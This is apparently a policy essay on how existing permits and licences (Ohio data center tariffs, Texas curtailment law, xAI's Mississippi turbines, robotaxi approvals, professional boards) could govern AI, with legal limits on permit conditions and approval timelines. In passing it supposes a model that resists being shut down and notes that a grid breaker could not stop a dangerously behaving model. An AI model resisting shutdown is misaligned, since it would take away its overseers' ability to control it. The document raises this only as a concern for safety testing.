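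Roughly 70 percent of the drop came at the study stage, when a developer needed only a site and a fee of at most $100,000. That is little money for a project of this size, so much of the 30 gigawatts was probably never going to be built. Critics say the utility overstated the initial demand, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. If they are right, the drop exaggerates the tariff's effect. It is unclear whether the Ohio Supreme Court has ruled on the dispute.

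The tariff may also have turned away some real projects. The Buckeye Institute, a think tank that opposes the tariff, warns in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that it could drive data centers to other states. The figures don't distinguish projects that were never real from projects that moved to another state, such as Indiana. But large developers are still coming to Ohio. In October 2026, AEP Ohio's parent company reported a contract for a 10.4-gigawatt data center there (Howland, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, 2026). That is nearly twice the total capacity developers had signed for under the tariff by February. The tariff may still have deterred smaller developers, who would find the collateral hardest to raise.

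Even after this filtering, AEP Ohio had nearly 18 gigawatts of data centers under contract in February, including those that signed before the tariff. The combined peak demand of its Ohio customers has recently been between 8 and 10.5 gigawatts. The tariff makes data centers pay for much of the equipment they ask for but does not limit how many connect.

The tariff also did not fully settle who pays for the electricity itself. Ohio customers can choose their own energy supplier or take a default supply that the utility buys for customers who don't choose one. A large data center that suddenly switched to the default supply could raise the price households pay for it. In August 2026, PUCO (2026) ordered AEP Ohio to require 180 days' notice from data centers that want to return to the default supply, and to charge them the full cost of the energy it buys for them.

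### Texas's curtailment duties

Texas's 2025 law on large power users, *S.B. No. 6*, sets which customers lose power first when the grid runs short. It creates two duties to cut demand, known as curtailment, and one voluntary program.

The broadest duty covers any customer that connects directly to high-voltage transmission lines after 2025. The customer must have equipment that lets the utility cut its power when the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), orders utilities to disconnect customers to prevent a wider collapse. The law exempts critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities.

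ERCOT can act somewhat earlier at large sites that have their own backup generators. These are sites with new or expanded connections above 75 megawatts whose generators can carry at least half of their demand. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility order such a site to run its generators or reduce its demand. The law does not exempt these sites from emissions limits, so a data center that has used up the generator hours in its air permit would have to shut down computers instead.

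Under the voluntary program, customers with demand of at least 75 megawatts can sell ERCOT a promise to cut their use on at least 24 hours' notice. Customers that already cut back when wholesale prices rise can't take part, so the state doesn't pay for reductions they would have made anyway.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas writes the detailed rules. In July 2026 it approved "ride-through" rules for how data centers respond to short disturbances in the grid's voltage or frequency. If many sites switch to backup power at the same moment, the sudden loss of demand can destabilize the grid for everyone else. A commission staff member wrote that each new large computing site adds to this risk, according to DiGangi (2026) in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*. In September the commission dropped a proposed nonrefundable connection fee and gave developers more time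 to reach their milestones, DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*.

### A conditional approval at a Texas wind farm

In an order of July 23, 2026, the Texas commission applied the law to a single project. Crusoe, a data center developer, wanted to put a 260-megawatt AI data center next to a wind farm and take power directly from it. It was the second data center planned for the site, and together the two would use about 525 megawatts, roughly twice what the wind farm can produce. Crusoe and Ensign, the company that plans to operate the site, argued that a duty to take everything offline was disproportionate.

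The commissioners approved the project but rejected that argument, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The data center must be able to cut its entire demand within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, if necessary by opening a physical breaker. ERCOT should give an hour's notice when it can. The site can't earn money from certain programs that pay customers to use less power, because the commission treats its emergency cuts as a duty rather than a service.

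Under the 2025 law, only the commission, ERCOT, the local utility and the companies in the arrangement can be parties to the proceeding, which excludes people who live nearby. In the Crusoe case, the commission's staff argued that a natural gas producer and a group of power companies had no standing, and the final order didn't address the producer's or the group's objections. The commission has 60 days after receiving ERCOT's study to approve the arrangement, refuse it or set conditions. If it misses the deadline, the arrangement takes effect automatically.

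The breaker is probably the closest thing to an off switch in any of these permits. But the order allows its use only in grid emergencies, so nobody could use it to stop a model that was behaving dangerously. The operator would also have time to save its work and send users' requests to another data center, and the computers might keep running on backup power. Chris Talley, a co-founder of the energy company GridTracker, thinks such sites will now need enough backup power to run without the grid for a meaningful period, though he called this an "untested assumption."

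### xAI's gas turbines

Some companies would rather generate their own power than wait for the grid. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, installed gas turbines for the data centers in the Memphis area that run its chatbot, Grok. Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black community in south Memphis, had already fought turbines at the first data center, Colossus 1, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. The county's air pollution board dismissed an appeal by the civil rights organization NAACP and a local group as moot in December 2025. (The source for the board's vote, *Wiki/Primary documents*, is an anonymous wiki.)

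The turbines for the newer Colossus 2 are in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, so Mississippi regulates their emissions. xAI began installing them in August 2025 without an air permit. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality had told the company that it didn't need one because the turbines were "mobile" and would stay for less than a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. The department classified them as mobile partly because of how xAI mounted them, even though they ran at a fixed location, DeSoto County News reported.

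A company can keep replacing or adding temporary machines, so an exemption for them can easily become permanent in practice. xAI started with 18 turbines and had 57 by mid-May 2026, according to court filings described in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

Mississippi eventually issued a permit on March 10. NAACP (2026) condemned the decision the same day, saying that regulators had ignored public concern about air quality. The permit allows 41 turbines, according to NAACP (2026). The NAACP and two local groups appealed it on April 9. Even after the state set this limit, the site had 16 more turbines than the permit covered, according to the May filings. An air permit can limit pollutants, but it wouldn't normally deal with the nearly constant noise that Southaven residents describe. They have brought a separate class action over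 the noise.

#### The federal lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue over violations that regulators have not acted on. The NAACP sued on April 14, 2026. In a court brief published by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing it, the NAACP argues that xAI needed a permit before building the plant as well as one to operate it. The construction permit matters because cleaner equipment is cheapest to choose before a plant is built. The NAACP wants the court to shut the plant, order better pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,400 per day.

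One violation a day at the maximum rate from August 1, 2025, to the end of October 2026 would come to about $57 million. That is a large penalty compared with those in the cases against Cruise and First Chicago, but large AI data centers cost billions of dollars, and a company might well accept it to open a year earlier. An order to turn off the turbines would matter much more. The NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction in May, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled.

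In June, the US Justice Department asked to join the case and end it, citing national security. xAI later told a federal appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting. Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency could join the case but that the government couldn't end it on its own (The Dispute Index, 2026, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government has that power (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

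On October 30, Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She held that the NAACP has the right to sue under the Clean Air Act (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*) and that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federal clean air plan (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*). This badly weakens xAI's main defense, but the court has not decided whether the company broke the law.

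California's DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road 22 days after a crash, while Southaven's turbines have run for more than a year during a dispute over whether they needed permission. This is partly because California's regulator wanted to act, whereas Mississippi's had accepted the exemption and left enforcement to a private group. Grok's capabilities have come up in the case mainly as a reason to keep its power on.

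### Do any of these terms apply to the models?

AEP Ohio's tariff is about cost, and the terms in Texas's law are mostly about reliability. Air permits deal with emissions, and local approvals with land, noise and water. None of the terms in the tariff, the Texas law or the Crusoe order concerns how AI models behave. No data center permit seems to require safety tests of a model, limit the size of a training run or make the operator report what its computers are doing.

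Power, air and building permits each address the harm that the issuing body was set up to prevent. A utility needs to know how much power a site will draw and how quickly that demand will grow, because it has to build the lines. Those figures also put a rough ceiling on how much computing the site can do, which could help a regulator find sites where very large training runs are possible. But they don't show which model is running or whether anyone has tested it. Whether a utility commission could lawfully require such tests depends on its enabling statute.

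A large data center may run many models for many customers, and a company can run one model in dozens of data centers under different local rules. If one county required safety tests for every model run in data centers there, a company could run an untested model elsewhere and still offer it to the county's residents over the internet.

### Moving the work to another site

Data center projects are easiest to move before construction. Texas requires large customers to tell the utility whether they have a similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw the current one. Legislators probably added this rule because developers don't always commit to one site from the start. A strict permit condition in one place may therefore just move the data center, its tax revenue and its pollution to another.

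A company can move the work done in a data center to another site. A trained model is a set of files, which it can copy to any data center with suitable chips. Users rarely notice where their answers come from, since a few hundredths of a second of extra delay makes little difference in a conversation. Training is harder to relocate because the largest runs need many thousands of chips with very fast links between them. But developers routinely save a run's progress, so they can stop it at one site and continue at another that has enough compatible chips.

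The main obstacle to moving work to another data center is a lack of spare capacity. A company whose other data centers are full has nowhere to send the work, and new sites take years to connect to the grid. Generating power on site is also difficult because turbines are in short supply. In *AEP secures 13 GW of gas turbines* (Howland, 2026), Bill Fehrman of AEP, AEP Ohio's parent, called them "a scarce resource", and AEP had secured 13 gigawatts of them for itself. Contracts like Ohio's also make moving expensive, since a company that empties a data center still owes the minimum charges.

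While power is scarce, a refusal or a long delay can reduce how much computing a company can do. People who want AI development to slow down may welcome that, but it is a poor way to make AI safer because it holds back a careful developer as much as a reckless one. The company also decides how to use the power it has left, and its power contract would not stop it from cutting safety testing to keep the work that brings in the most money.

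## What may a licensing body lawfully demand?

Utility commissions have so far asked data centers for money, notice and cuts in electricity use. An official who wanted more influence over AI might want them to ask for more. Suppose a state commission let utilities connect a new data center of 100 megawatts or more only if the developer of every large AI model that runs there had passed specified safety tests. The tests measure whether the model gives useful help with making a biological weapon and whether it resists being shut down.

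This rule is hypothetical, and no commission seems to have proposed one like it. It is a useful example because nearly every legal limit on permit conditions bears on it.

### The enabling statute

A licensing body has only the powers that its enabling statute or the state constitution gives it. State legislatures typically tell utility commissions to keep rates just and reasonable and service safe, adequate and reliable. Some use broader language, as in California, where the commission may do what is "necessary and convenient" in supervising utilities. The state's courts require any such extra power to be "cognate and germane" to utility regulation.

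The commission regulates the utility. The data center is only the utility's customer, and the AI developer may be renting computers from the data center. This indirect relationship alone doesn't invalidate the rule, because a customer's software can affect the grid. When thousands of chips pause together during a training run, a site's demand can change by many megawatts within seconds. A commission could probably require tests of the software that smooths out those changes. It would have a much harder time justifying tests of a model's answers about pathogens, because it would have to show how those answers relate to electric service.

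The US Supreme Court considered a similar stretch of authority in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). The civil rights group wanted the federal energy regulator to forbid racial discrimination in hiring by the companies it regulated, citing the regulator's duty to serve the "public interest." The Court read that phrase in light of the statutes' purpose, plentiful energy at reasonable prices. It held that the regulator could consider discrimination only where it affected rates, for example if a company tried to charge customers for the cost of losing a discrimination case. State courts don't have to read their own statutes this way, but the reasoning fits the hypothetical rule closely.

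The commission could make a serious argument in reply that a model skilled at hacking threatens the grid itself, which would make the model's safety a reliability issue. But refusing to connect one data center would do little to prevent an attack, because someone could use the model from a data center in any state. The commission can protect the grid more directly by making utilities improve their own defenses.

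The rule would also conflict with two old duties of utilities. A utility with a local monopoly must generally serve anyone in its territory who meets its lawful terms and pays. It can make a customer wait when the grid lacks capacity, but it normally can't refuse service because it disapproves of the customer's business. It also can't discriminate unduly, meaning it needs a reason connected with the service to treat customers differently. Ohio's special terms for data centers are based on the size of their demand and the cost of building for it. Two data centers with the same pattern of demand cost the same to serve, even if one runs a tested model and the other an untested one.

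A state legislature could remove most of these problems by giving the commission explicit power to require model tests. Some licensing bodies already have authority that fits the AI they regulate. For example, the California DMV has authority over road safety, and insurance departments have authority over unfairly discriminatory rates.

### Evidence and reasons

Even with explicit authority, the commission would need evidence for the tests it chose. Courts usually ask whether the record adequately supports an agency's decision and whether the agency explained it. In the best-known federal statement of this standard, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency must connect the facts it found to the choice it made. The Court rejected the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. The government had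 found fault with the automatic belts but never explained why it didn't simply require airbags. State courts apply broadly similar standards.

For the model-testing rule, the commission would have to show that the tests predict dangerous behavior outside the laboratory and justify the passing score. If a model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests, the commission needs a reason for setting the minimum at 99 percent instead of 97. It would also have to explain why it tests when a data center connects, since the center lasts for decades and may be running a different model within months.

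Courts give agencies some latitude, as San Francisco found when it challenged Waymo's passenger permit. But a commission staffed by engineers and accountants would have little expertise in biological weapons, so it would probably need outside witnesses or a specialist agency to develop the tests.

Biber and Ruhl warn that if an agency adopts standard terms but then examines each applicant closely, a court may treat each approval as an individual order, which would require procedures the agency had hoped to avoid. They can't say exactly when that happens, and courts have disagreed about it. The commission could run into this problem if it published standard tests and then argued with each developer about the results.

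### Demands for land and money

The Constitution's Takings Clause requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A city that wants a strip of someone's land for a path therefore has to buy it. The city might instead wait until the owner needs a building permit and then ask for the strip for free. The Supreme Court has limited this tactic in four main cases.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission said the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, and would grant the permit only if they let the public walk along the beach behind it. The Supreme Court found no "essential nexus," or logical connection, between the harm and the demand, because a path on the beach doesn't help anyone on the road see the water. The commission could have protected the view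 by refusing the permit or limiting the height of the house, but it couldn't use its power to refuse to obtain something unrelated.

*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on the size of the demand. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing supply store and pave its parking lot. Tigard, Oregon, asked for land along a creek for a public greenway and another strip for a bicycle path. The project would affect flooding and traffic, so the demands had a logical connection to it. But the city had found only that the path "could" offset some of the extra traffic. The Court required "rough proportionality," meaning that the city must make some effort to measure the project's effects and match its demand to them.

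In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner refused to pay for work on public wetlands miles from his land, and the district denied his permit. The Court held that the same tests apply when an agency demands money and when it denies a permit because the applicant rejects its demand. Otherwise an agency could avoid *Nollan* by asking for cash, or by denying the permit until the applicant agrees.

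In the most recent case, El Dorado County, California, required George Sheetz to pay $23,420 for road improvements before he could put a manufactured home on his land. The county had taken the figure from a general fee schedule, without estimating the traffic from his house. California's courts had ruled that the tests applied only to demands that officials make case by case. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and held that the Takings Clause applies equally to conditions that a legislature imposes.

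The justices didn't decide how closely a standard fee must match each project. When the case returned to California, an appeals court upheld the fee because the county had used traffic studies, growth projections and estimates for each class of building. According to *Sheetz after Sheetz* (Hodges, 2026), the state's supreme court then ordered that opinion "de-published," so other courts can't rely on it, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. Hodges, one of Sheetz's lawyers, thinks the appeals court deferred too much to the county's method. He argues that a formula can hide a subsidy, with new homeowners paying for traffic from new shops.

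These tests matter for ordinary data center permits. Suppose a road needs a $10 million widening because of 1,500 new trips a day, and a data center will cause 300 of them. A county could easily defend charging the developer a fifth of the cost, or $2 million. Charging the full $10 million would probably fail the proportionality test. A demand for $2 million to fund an AI safety laboratory would probably fail the connection test, since the building permit deals with the building's effects.

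The hypothetical testing rule is different because it doesn't require land or a payment. A rule about a company's conduct usually isn't a demand for property, even if obeying it is expensive. Grid connections, robotaxi permits and medical licenses also aren't land-use permits. The Court said in *Koontz* that its ruling didn't affect ordinary taxes and user fees. So the property cases probably don't apply to most conditions that states attach to AI systems.

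The law on trade secrets is less certain. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court let the federal government require a pesticide maker to submit secret test data in return for permission to sell, as long as the company knew in advance how the government might use or disclose the data. A state could cite this ruling if it required an AI developer to hand over test results. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat ordinary sales of raisins as a special benefit for which the government may demand property. A developer would argue that running an AI service is also ordinary commerce rather than a special benefit.

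### Epstein's objection to permits

Richard Epstein's objection to permits is much broader than these rulings. He argues that permits reverse the proper order found in the common law, under which a landowner may generally build without asking and must pay damages if the building harms someone. A court weighs a project's harm against its value before stopping it. An official can block the project simply by denying a permit, and Epstein called the use of this power a "racket."

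The law professor Jason Scott Johnston develops the point with federal wetlands permits. Governments justify these permits as a way to prevent harm that money can't repair, but he argues that regulators often allow the development if the owner pays a private firm to preserve land somewhere else. If a payment makes the harm acceptable, it's hard to maintain that money couldn't repair it.

Epstein's concern applies to much of the AI industry, because its companies are in a hurry. Suppose a month's delay costs a data center developer $20 million, and a licensing body demands $5 million for something unrelated to the project. A year-long lawsuit would cost the developer $240 million in delay, so it will pay the $5 million even if it is sure to win. Most demands of this kind never reach a court, so a rule against unlawful conditions protects applicants least when they are in the greatest hurry.

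His preferred alternative works less well for some of the same technology. Damages can't deter a company from risking harm that would cost many times more than it could pay. They also don't help much when victims can't trace the cause, as with a patient who never learns that software approved the wrong refill.

Epstein gives too little weight to the safeguards on permits, including public rulemaking and appeals to a court. In a review on Jotwell, a site for discussing legal scholarship, a law professor concluded that Biber and Ruhl had more than answered Epstein. The reviewer also argued that a tax moves money from the company to the public, while a long application uses up the time of everyone involved, so it is a wasteful way to discourage an activity. This counts against using slow permits as a hidden way to hold back AI.

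### When a condition restricts speech

Since the 1930s, courts have usually upheld economic regulation, including most business licensing, if it has any rational basis, as the law journal article *Business Licensing and Constitutional Liberty* explains. A company that challenges a limit on its robotaxis by claiming a constitutional freedom to do business is unlikely to win. Courts review a license much more strictly if it controls what people may say.

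The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, is the latest major ruling on speech by licensed professionals. Colorado barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but expressly let them offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, argued that the law restricted her speech. Lower courts had treated the law as a regulation of medical treatment and reviewed it leniently.

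Eight justices sided with Chiles. The majority held that talk therapy is speech even if a state calls it treatment, and that Colorado had allowed one view and banned another. A state can almost never make that kind of rule, and a professional license doesn't reduce a speaker's protection. The Court sent the case back for stricter review.

The ruling leaves a lot of professional regulation in place. The majority observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, and that a state's interest in those doesn't automatically let it dictate a professional's point of view. States can still regulate conduct that happens to involve speech, and can require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech. Patients can still sue for malpractice, but must prove an injury. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting speech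 on a subject without favoring a side would raise a "more difficult question." Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented because she thought the majority had ignored the states' long-established power over medical care.

Lawyers disagree about how far the decision will go. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) expects it to affect challenges to other laws on medical practice. QOSHE's opinion article *Occupational licensing has a First Amendment problem* (2026) predicts serious trouble for a set of little-known licensing laws. The Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* argues that the Court overlooked the many ways governments regulate professional advice to protect patients and clients.

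For AI, it is uncertain whether a model's output counts as speech in the first place. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. It is unclear whether any appeals court has settled the question. Even if software has no rights of its own, its developer may claim to be speaking through it, and its users may claim a right to receive what it produces.

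If courts do treat AI output as speech, they might sort permit conditions roughly as follows:

| Condition | Likely review |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi must stay off freeways in fog | Lenient, because driving isn't speech |
| A prescribing AI must refer pregnant patients to a physician | Fairly lenient, because prescribing is conduct |
| A chatbot must tell users that it is not a licensed therapist | Fairly lenient, if the statement is factual and uncontroversial |
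| A therapy chatbot must recognize suicidal statements before it can serve the public | Unsettled; it resembles a test of qualifications, but the chatbot only talks |
| A therapy chatbot may support a client's choice but may not question it | Very strict, because the state has taken a side |

The hypothetical biological weapons test would depend on the subject of a model's answers but wouldn't favor a political or moral view. If strict review applied, the state would need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but the remedy would be harder to justify, since refusing power to an entire data center would also shut out every harmless model someone wanted to run there. Withholding permission from only the dangerous model would be narrower. The shutdown test is less of a problem because it measures what a system does when someone tries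 to turn it off.

The amount of discretion a licensing law gives officials also matters. The First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that licensing of activities not usually associated with expression gets little or no free speech scrutiny. But in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected an ordinance that let a mayor decide, with almost no standards, who could place newspaper racks on city property. A mayor with that much discretion could punish a critical newspaper without admitting the reason. A state that licensed chatbots under a vague "public interest" standard would invite the same objection. Published tests with fixed passing scores would be much safer legally.

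### Boards run by competitors

Many occupational boards consist largely of people who practice the occupation and may have a financial interest in keeping others out. Utility commissioners, by contrast, don't generally sell electricity or AI services.

Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practicing dentists. When other businesses began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them to stop, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service. The letters warned of criminal liability, and the businesses left the market. The state's dentistry law didn't mention teeth whitening, so the board had decided on its own that whitening was dentistry.

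The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, brought a case against the board. State policies are normally immune from federal antitrust law, even when they reduce competition. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation has this immunity only if the state actively supervises its decisions. The supervisor can't be a competitor, must have the power to veto or change a decision, and must actually review its substance rather than merely be able to intervene.

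Suppose that a medical board with a majority of practicing physicians orders an AI company to stop renewing prescriptions, on the grounds that it is practicing medicine without a license. The physicians may earn money from the visits that the software replaces, and most medical practice laws don't mention AI. If the state doesn't actively supervise the board, the board has no immunity from antitrust law and the company can sue. To win, the company would have to prove that the board had unreasonably restrained trade. Good evidence that the software was hurting patients might help the board, but the board would still have to defend its order in court against the claim that it restrained competition.

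A similar dispute arose over telehealth. In 2015, the Texas Medical Board required physicians in many cases to see patients in person before prescribing, and Teladoc, a company that sells remote consultations, sued. A federal judge temporarily blocked the rule and later refused to dismiss the case, finding that the state supervised the board too little. The legislature loosened the requirement in 2017, which ended the dispute before trial.

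The simplest way for a board to protect itself from antitrust liability is to have a state official with no practice of their own review its order before it takes effect. Utah's arrangement carries less antitrust risk because the physicians who objected to Doctronic could only advise the state, and antitrust law generally protects people who ask the government to act. However, an outside official may know much less medicine than the board, and could approve everything or overrule sound judgments about safety.

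### Federal vehicle and power law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so a license condition that is lawful under state law can still be invalid under federal law. Congress can expressly displace state rules by statute. A court can also find that a state rule conflicts with federal law, or that Congress meant to leave the states no room to regulate.

Under the main federal statute for cars, which dates from 1966, a state can't enforce its own standard for an aspect of a vehicle's performance if it differs from a federal safety standard covering the same aspect. States have kept the power to license drivers, set traffic rules and require insurance. There seems to be no federal standard yet for how well software must drive, which leaves California room to judge how well it does. The DMV's limits on areas, hours and weather are also closer to traditional rules about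 using a vehicle than to rules about building one. California would probably lose in court if it required a certain type of brake.

A new federal standard could limit what states may demand much more. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without airbags because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of protection. If regulators someday let makers of driverless cars choose among types of sensors, a state that insisted on one type could face the same argument. In 2017, the House passed a bill to bar states from regulating the design or performance of automated vehicles, but it died in the Senate. Lawmakers have introduced similar bills since, and none seems to have become law.

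Federal jurisdiction could also limit the hypothetical utility rule. Congress put interstate transmission and wholesale power sales under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and left retail service to the states. In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked FERC to consider taking over the rules for connecting very large customers directly to the interstate transmission system. It is unclear how far any final rule goes, but if it covers most large data centers, a state commission may have fewer connections to attach conditions to.

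### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order aimed at state AI laws. An executive order instructs federal officials but is not a statute, so it can't cancel a state permit condition just because the president considers the condition too burdensome.

The order can still put pressure on states through the actions it requires of officials. It directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws on grounds such as interference with interstate commerce. It also calls for an evaluation of state laws that "alter truthful model outputs" and restricts some federal funding, including broadband grants, for states that don't comply, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.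 A state might drop a licensing condition to keep its grant even if no court has found the condition unlawful. The state could also challenge the funding cut, since Congress decides what conditions come with federal money.

Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* lists the order's exceptions, which include child safety, states' own use of AI, and data center infrastructure other than "generally applicable permitting reforms." These exceptions limit only the legislation that White House staff must draft for Congress, and they don't stop the Justice Department from suing over a state law on one of those subjects. A state would have a weak argument that the hypothetical testing rule fits the data center exception, because the rule uses the data center's power supply to regulate the model.

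A president acting alone cannot erase state AI laws, but Congress can authorize an agency to write rules that displace state law, as it did for vehicle safety. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, therefore goes too far in arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported. An agency that tried to displace state laws on AI in general would have to find that authority in an existing statute, and the states would certainly contest it.

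The order hasn't stopped state legislatures so far. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer on the small news site Addicting Info, reports that by late October 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal AI statute and a court fight over Colorado's rules was under way.

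A statute would have a much more direct effect. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If Congress enacted that wording, a limit on where robotaxis may drive would probably survive, because it concerns the use of a finished system. The model-testing rule would be much less likely to survive. Its supporters could argue that it applies only when someone wants to run a model in a particular building, but a developer who has to pass the state's tests to get electricity would have to build the model to pass them.

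## Are permit conditions faster and better informed than new statutes?

A permit condition can survive every legal challenge and still be a worse way to govern AI than a new statute. A legislature has wider powers than any licensing body, and its laws can cover companies that don't need a permit. The practical case for permits is that they are quicker and the officials who write the terms know more about the product. Both claims can be roughly checked, because most of these decisions have dates and many have published reasons.

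### The argument for using existing permits

A licensing body already has authority over the activity, so it can act without waiting for a legislature. It can write terms for a single product, such as a speed limit for a car that handles fast roads badly. The company then has to report what happens, and the reports reveal problems that nobody foresaw. The licensing body can then change the terms, which is usually easier than amending a law.

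In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem that this process might solve. While a technology is new, society can still change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A permit that covers ten cars and requires its holder to report crashes fits that advice much better than a law that either bans the cars or allows them everywhere.

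*Regulating Robotaxis*, an April 2026 article in the *Southern California Law Review*, applies the dilemma to driverless cars. About 92 percent of American households have a vehicle and might resist new burdens on it, but few people depend on robotaxis yet. Companies have also deployed automated vehicles only in fleets, and a fleet owner can follow complicated rules more easily than millions of separate drivers can. The article predicts that the opportunity to regulate them easily will pass as robotaxis become popular. It cites Uber, which established itself in many cities before their governments could enforce the old rules or write new ones.

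Governments disagree about whether to regulate a new technology before or after there is real-world data on it. In 2022, a United Nations forum on road safety adopted a resolution that mentioned the need to consider scientific evidence when introducing new technologies. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, the American delegates accepted this wording because they thought it meant that regulation should come after the data, while the Europeans thought it meant the opposite and accepted it for that reason. A staged permit is a reasonable compromise, since the first rules and the first data arrive together.

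In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), law professor Ian Ayres and criminologist John Braithwaite set out a theory of enforcement that suits permits well. They arranged sanctions in a pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, then to suspending the company's license, and finally to revoking it. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end near the bottom because companies know they could lose their license.

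A licensing body usually controls the top two levels of this pyramid, while an agency that enforces an ordinary statute may have only the fines in the middle. But Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator with a single drastic penalty will rarely dare to use it. California's 2026 rules for driverless cars partly address this problem by giving the DMV milder steps to take first.

### How long permit decisions take

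The dates for most of the advice letters below come from a status page kept by the California Public Utilities Commission.

| Decision | Measured from | Measured to | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's first letter (paid driverless rides) | Filing, Nov. 5, 2021 | Commissioners' vote, June 2, 2022 | 209 |
| Waymo's first letter (paid driverless rides) | Filing, Dec. 12, 2022 | Commissioners' vote, Aug. 10, 2023 | 241 |
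| Cruise's second letter (expansion) | Filing, Dec. 16, 2022 | Commissioners' vote, Aug. 10, 2023 | 237 |
| Waymo's second letter (expansion) | Filing, Jan. 19, 2024 | Staff approval, March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| Waymo's third letter (expansion) | Filing, March 26, 2025 | Staff approval, May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| Waymo's fourth letter (expansion, new vehicle) | Filing, Jan. 28, 2026 | Staff approval, Aug. 14, 2026 | 198 |
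| Tesla in Nevada, interim order | Application, June 5, 2026 | Order, July 27, 2026 | 52 |
| Tesla in Nevada, full approval | Interim order, July 27, 2026 | Vote, Aug. 20, 2026 | 24 |
| Cruise's suspension | Crash, Oct. 2, 2023 | DMV order, Oct. 24, 2023 | 22 |
| Waymo's freeway restriction | Incident, Nov. 5, 2026 | DMV order, Nov. 11, 2026 | 6 |
| Utilities commission's current rulemaking | Opening, Aug. 28, 2025 | Draft decision, Sept. 4, 2026 | 372 |

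Approval time seems to depend more on who makes the decision than on what the company requests. Cruise's and Waymo's first letters are comparable because in both cases the commissioners were deciding whether a company could charge for driverless rides for the first time. Each took seven or eight months. In its second letter, Cruise asked only for an expansion, but the request also went to the commissioners and took almost as long. When Waymo asked for an expansion about a year later, staff approved it in 42 days.

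The commissioners' later review of the staff's approval didn't hold Waymo up, because an approved letter stays in effect in the meantime.

The same staff reviewed Waymo's second, third and fourth letters using the same procedure, so the review times are also comparable. The fourth letter covered a much larger area and a new vehicle, but that explains only part of the delay. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's approval, 93 days passed before staff asked Waymo for more information. Waymo answered in 14 days, and staff took another 91 to decide.

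These figures exclude the DMV's review, which comes first. The DMV approved the larger area and the new vehicle on November 21, 2025, and Waymo then took 68 days to file its letter. The process took 266 days from the DMV's approval to the first permitted fare in the new areas.

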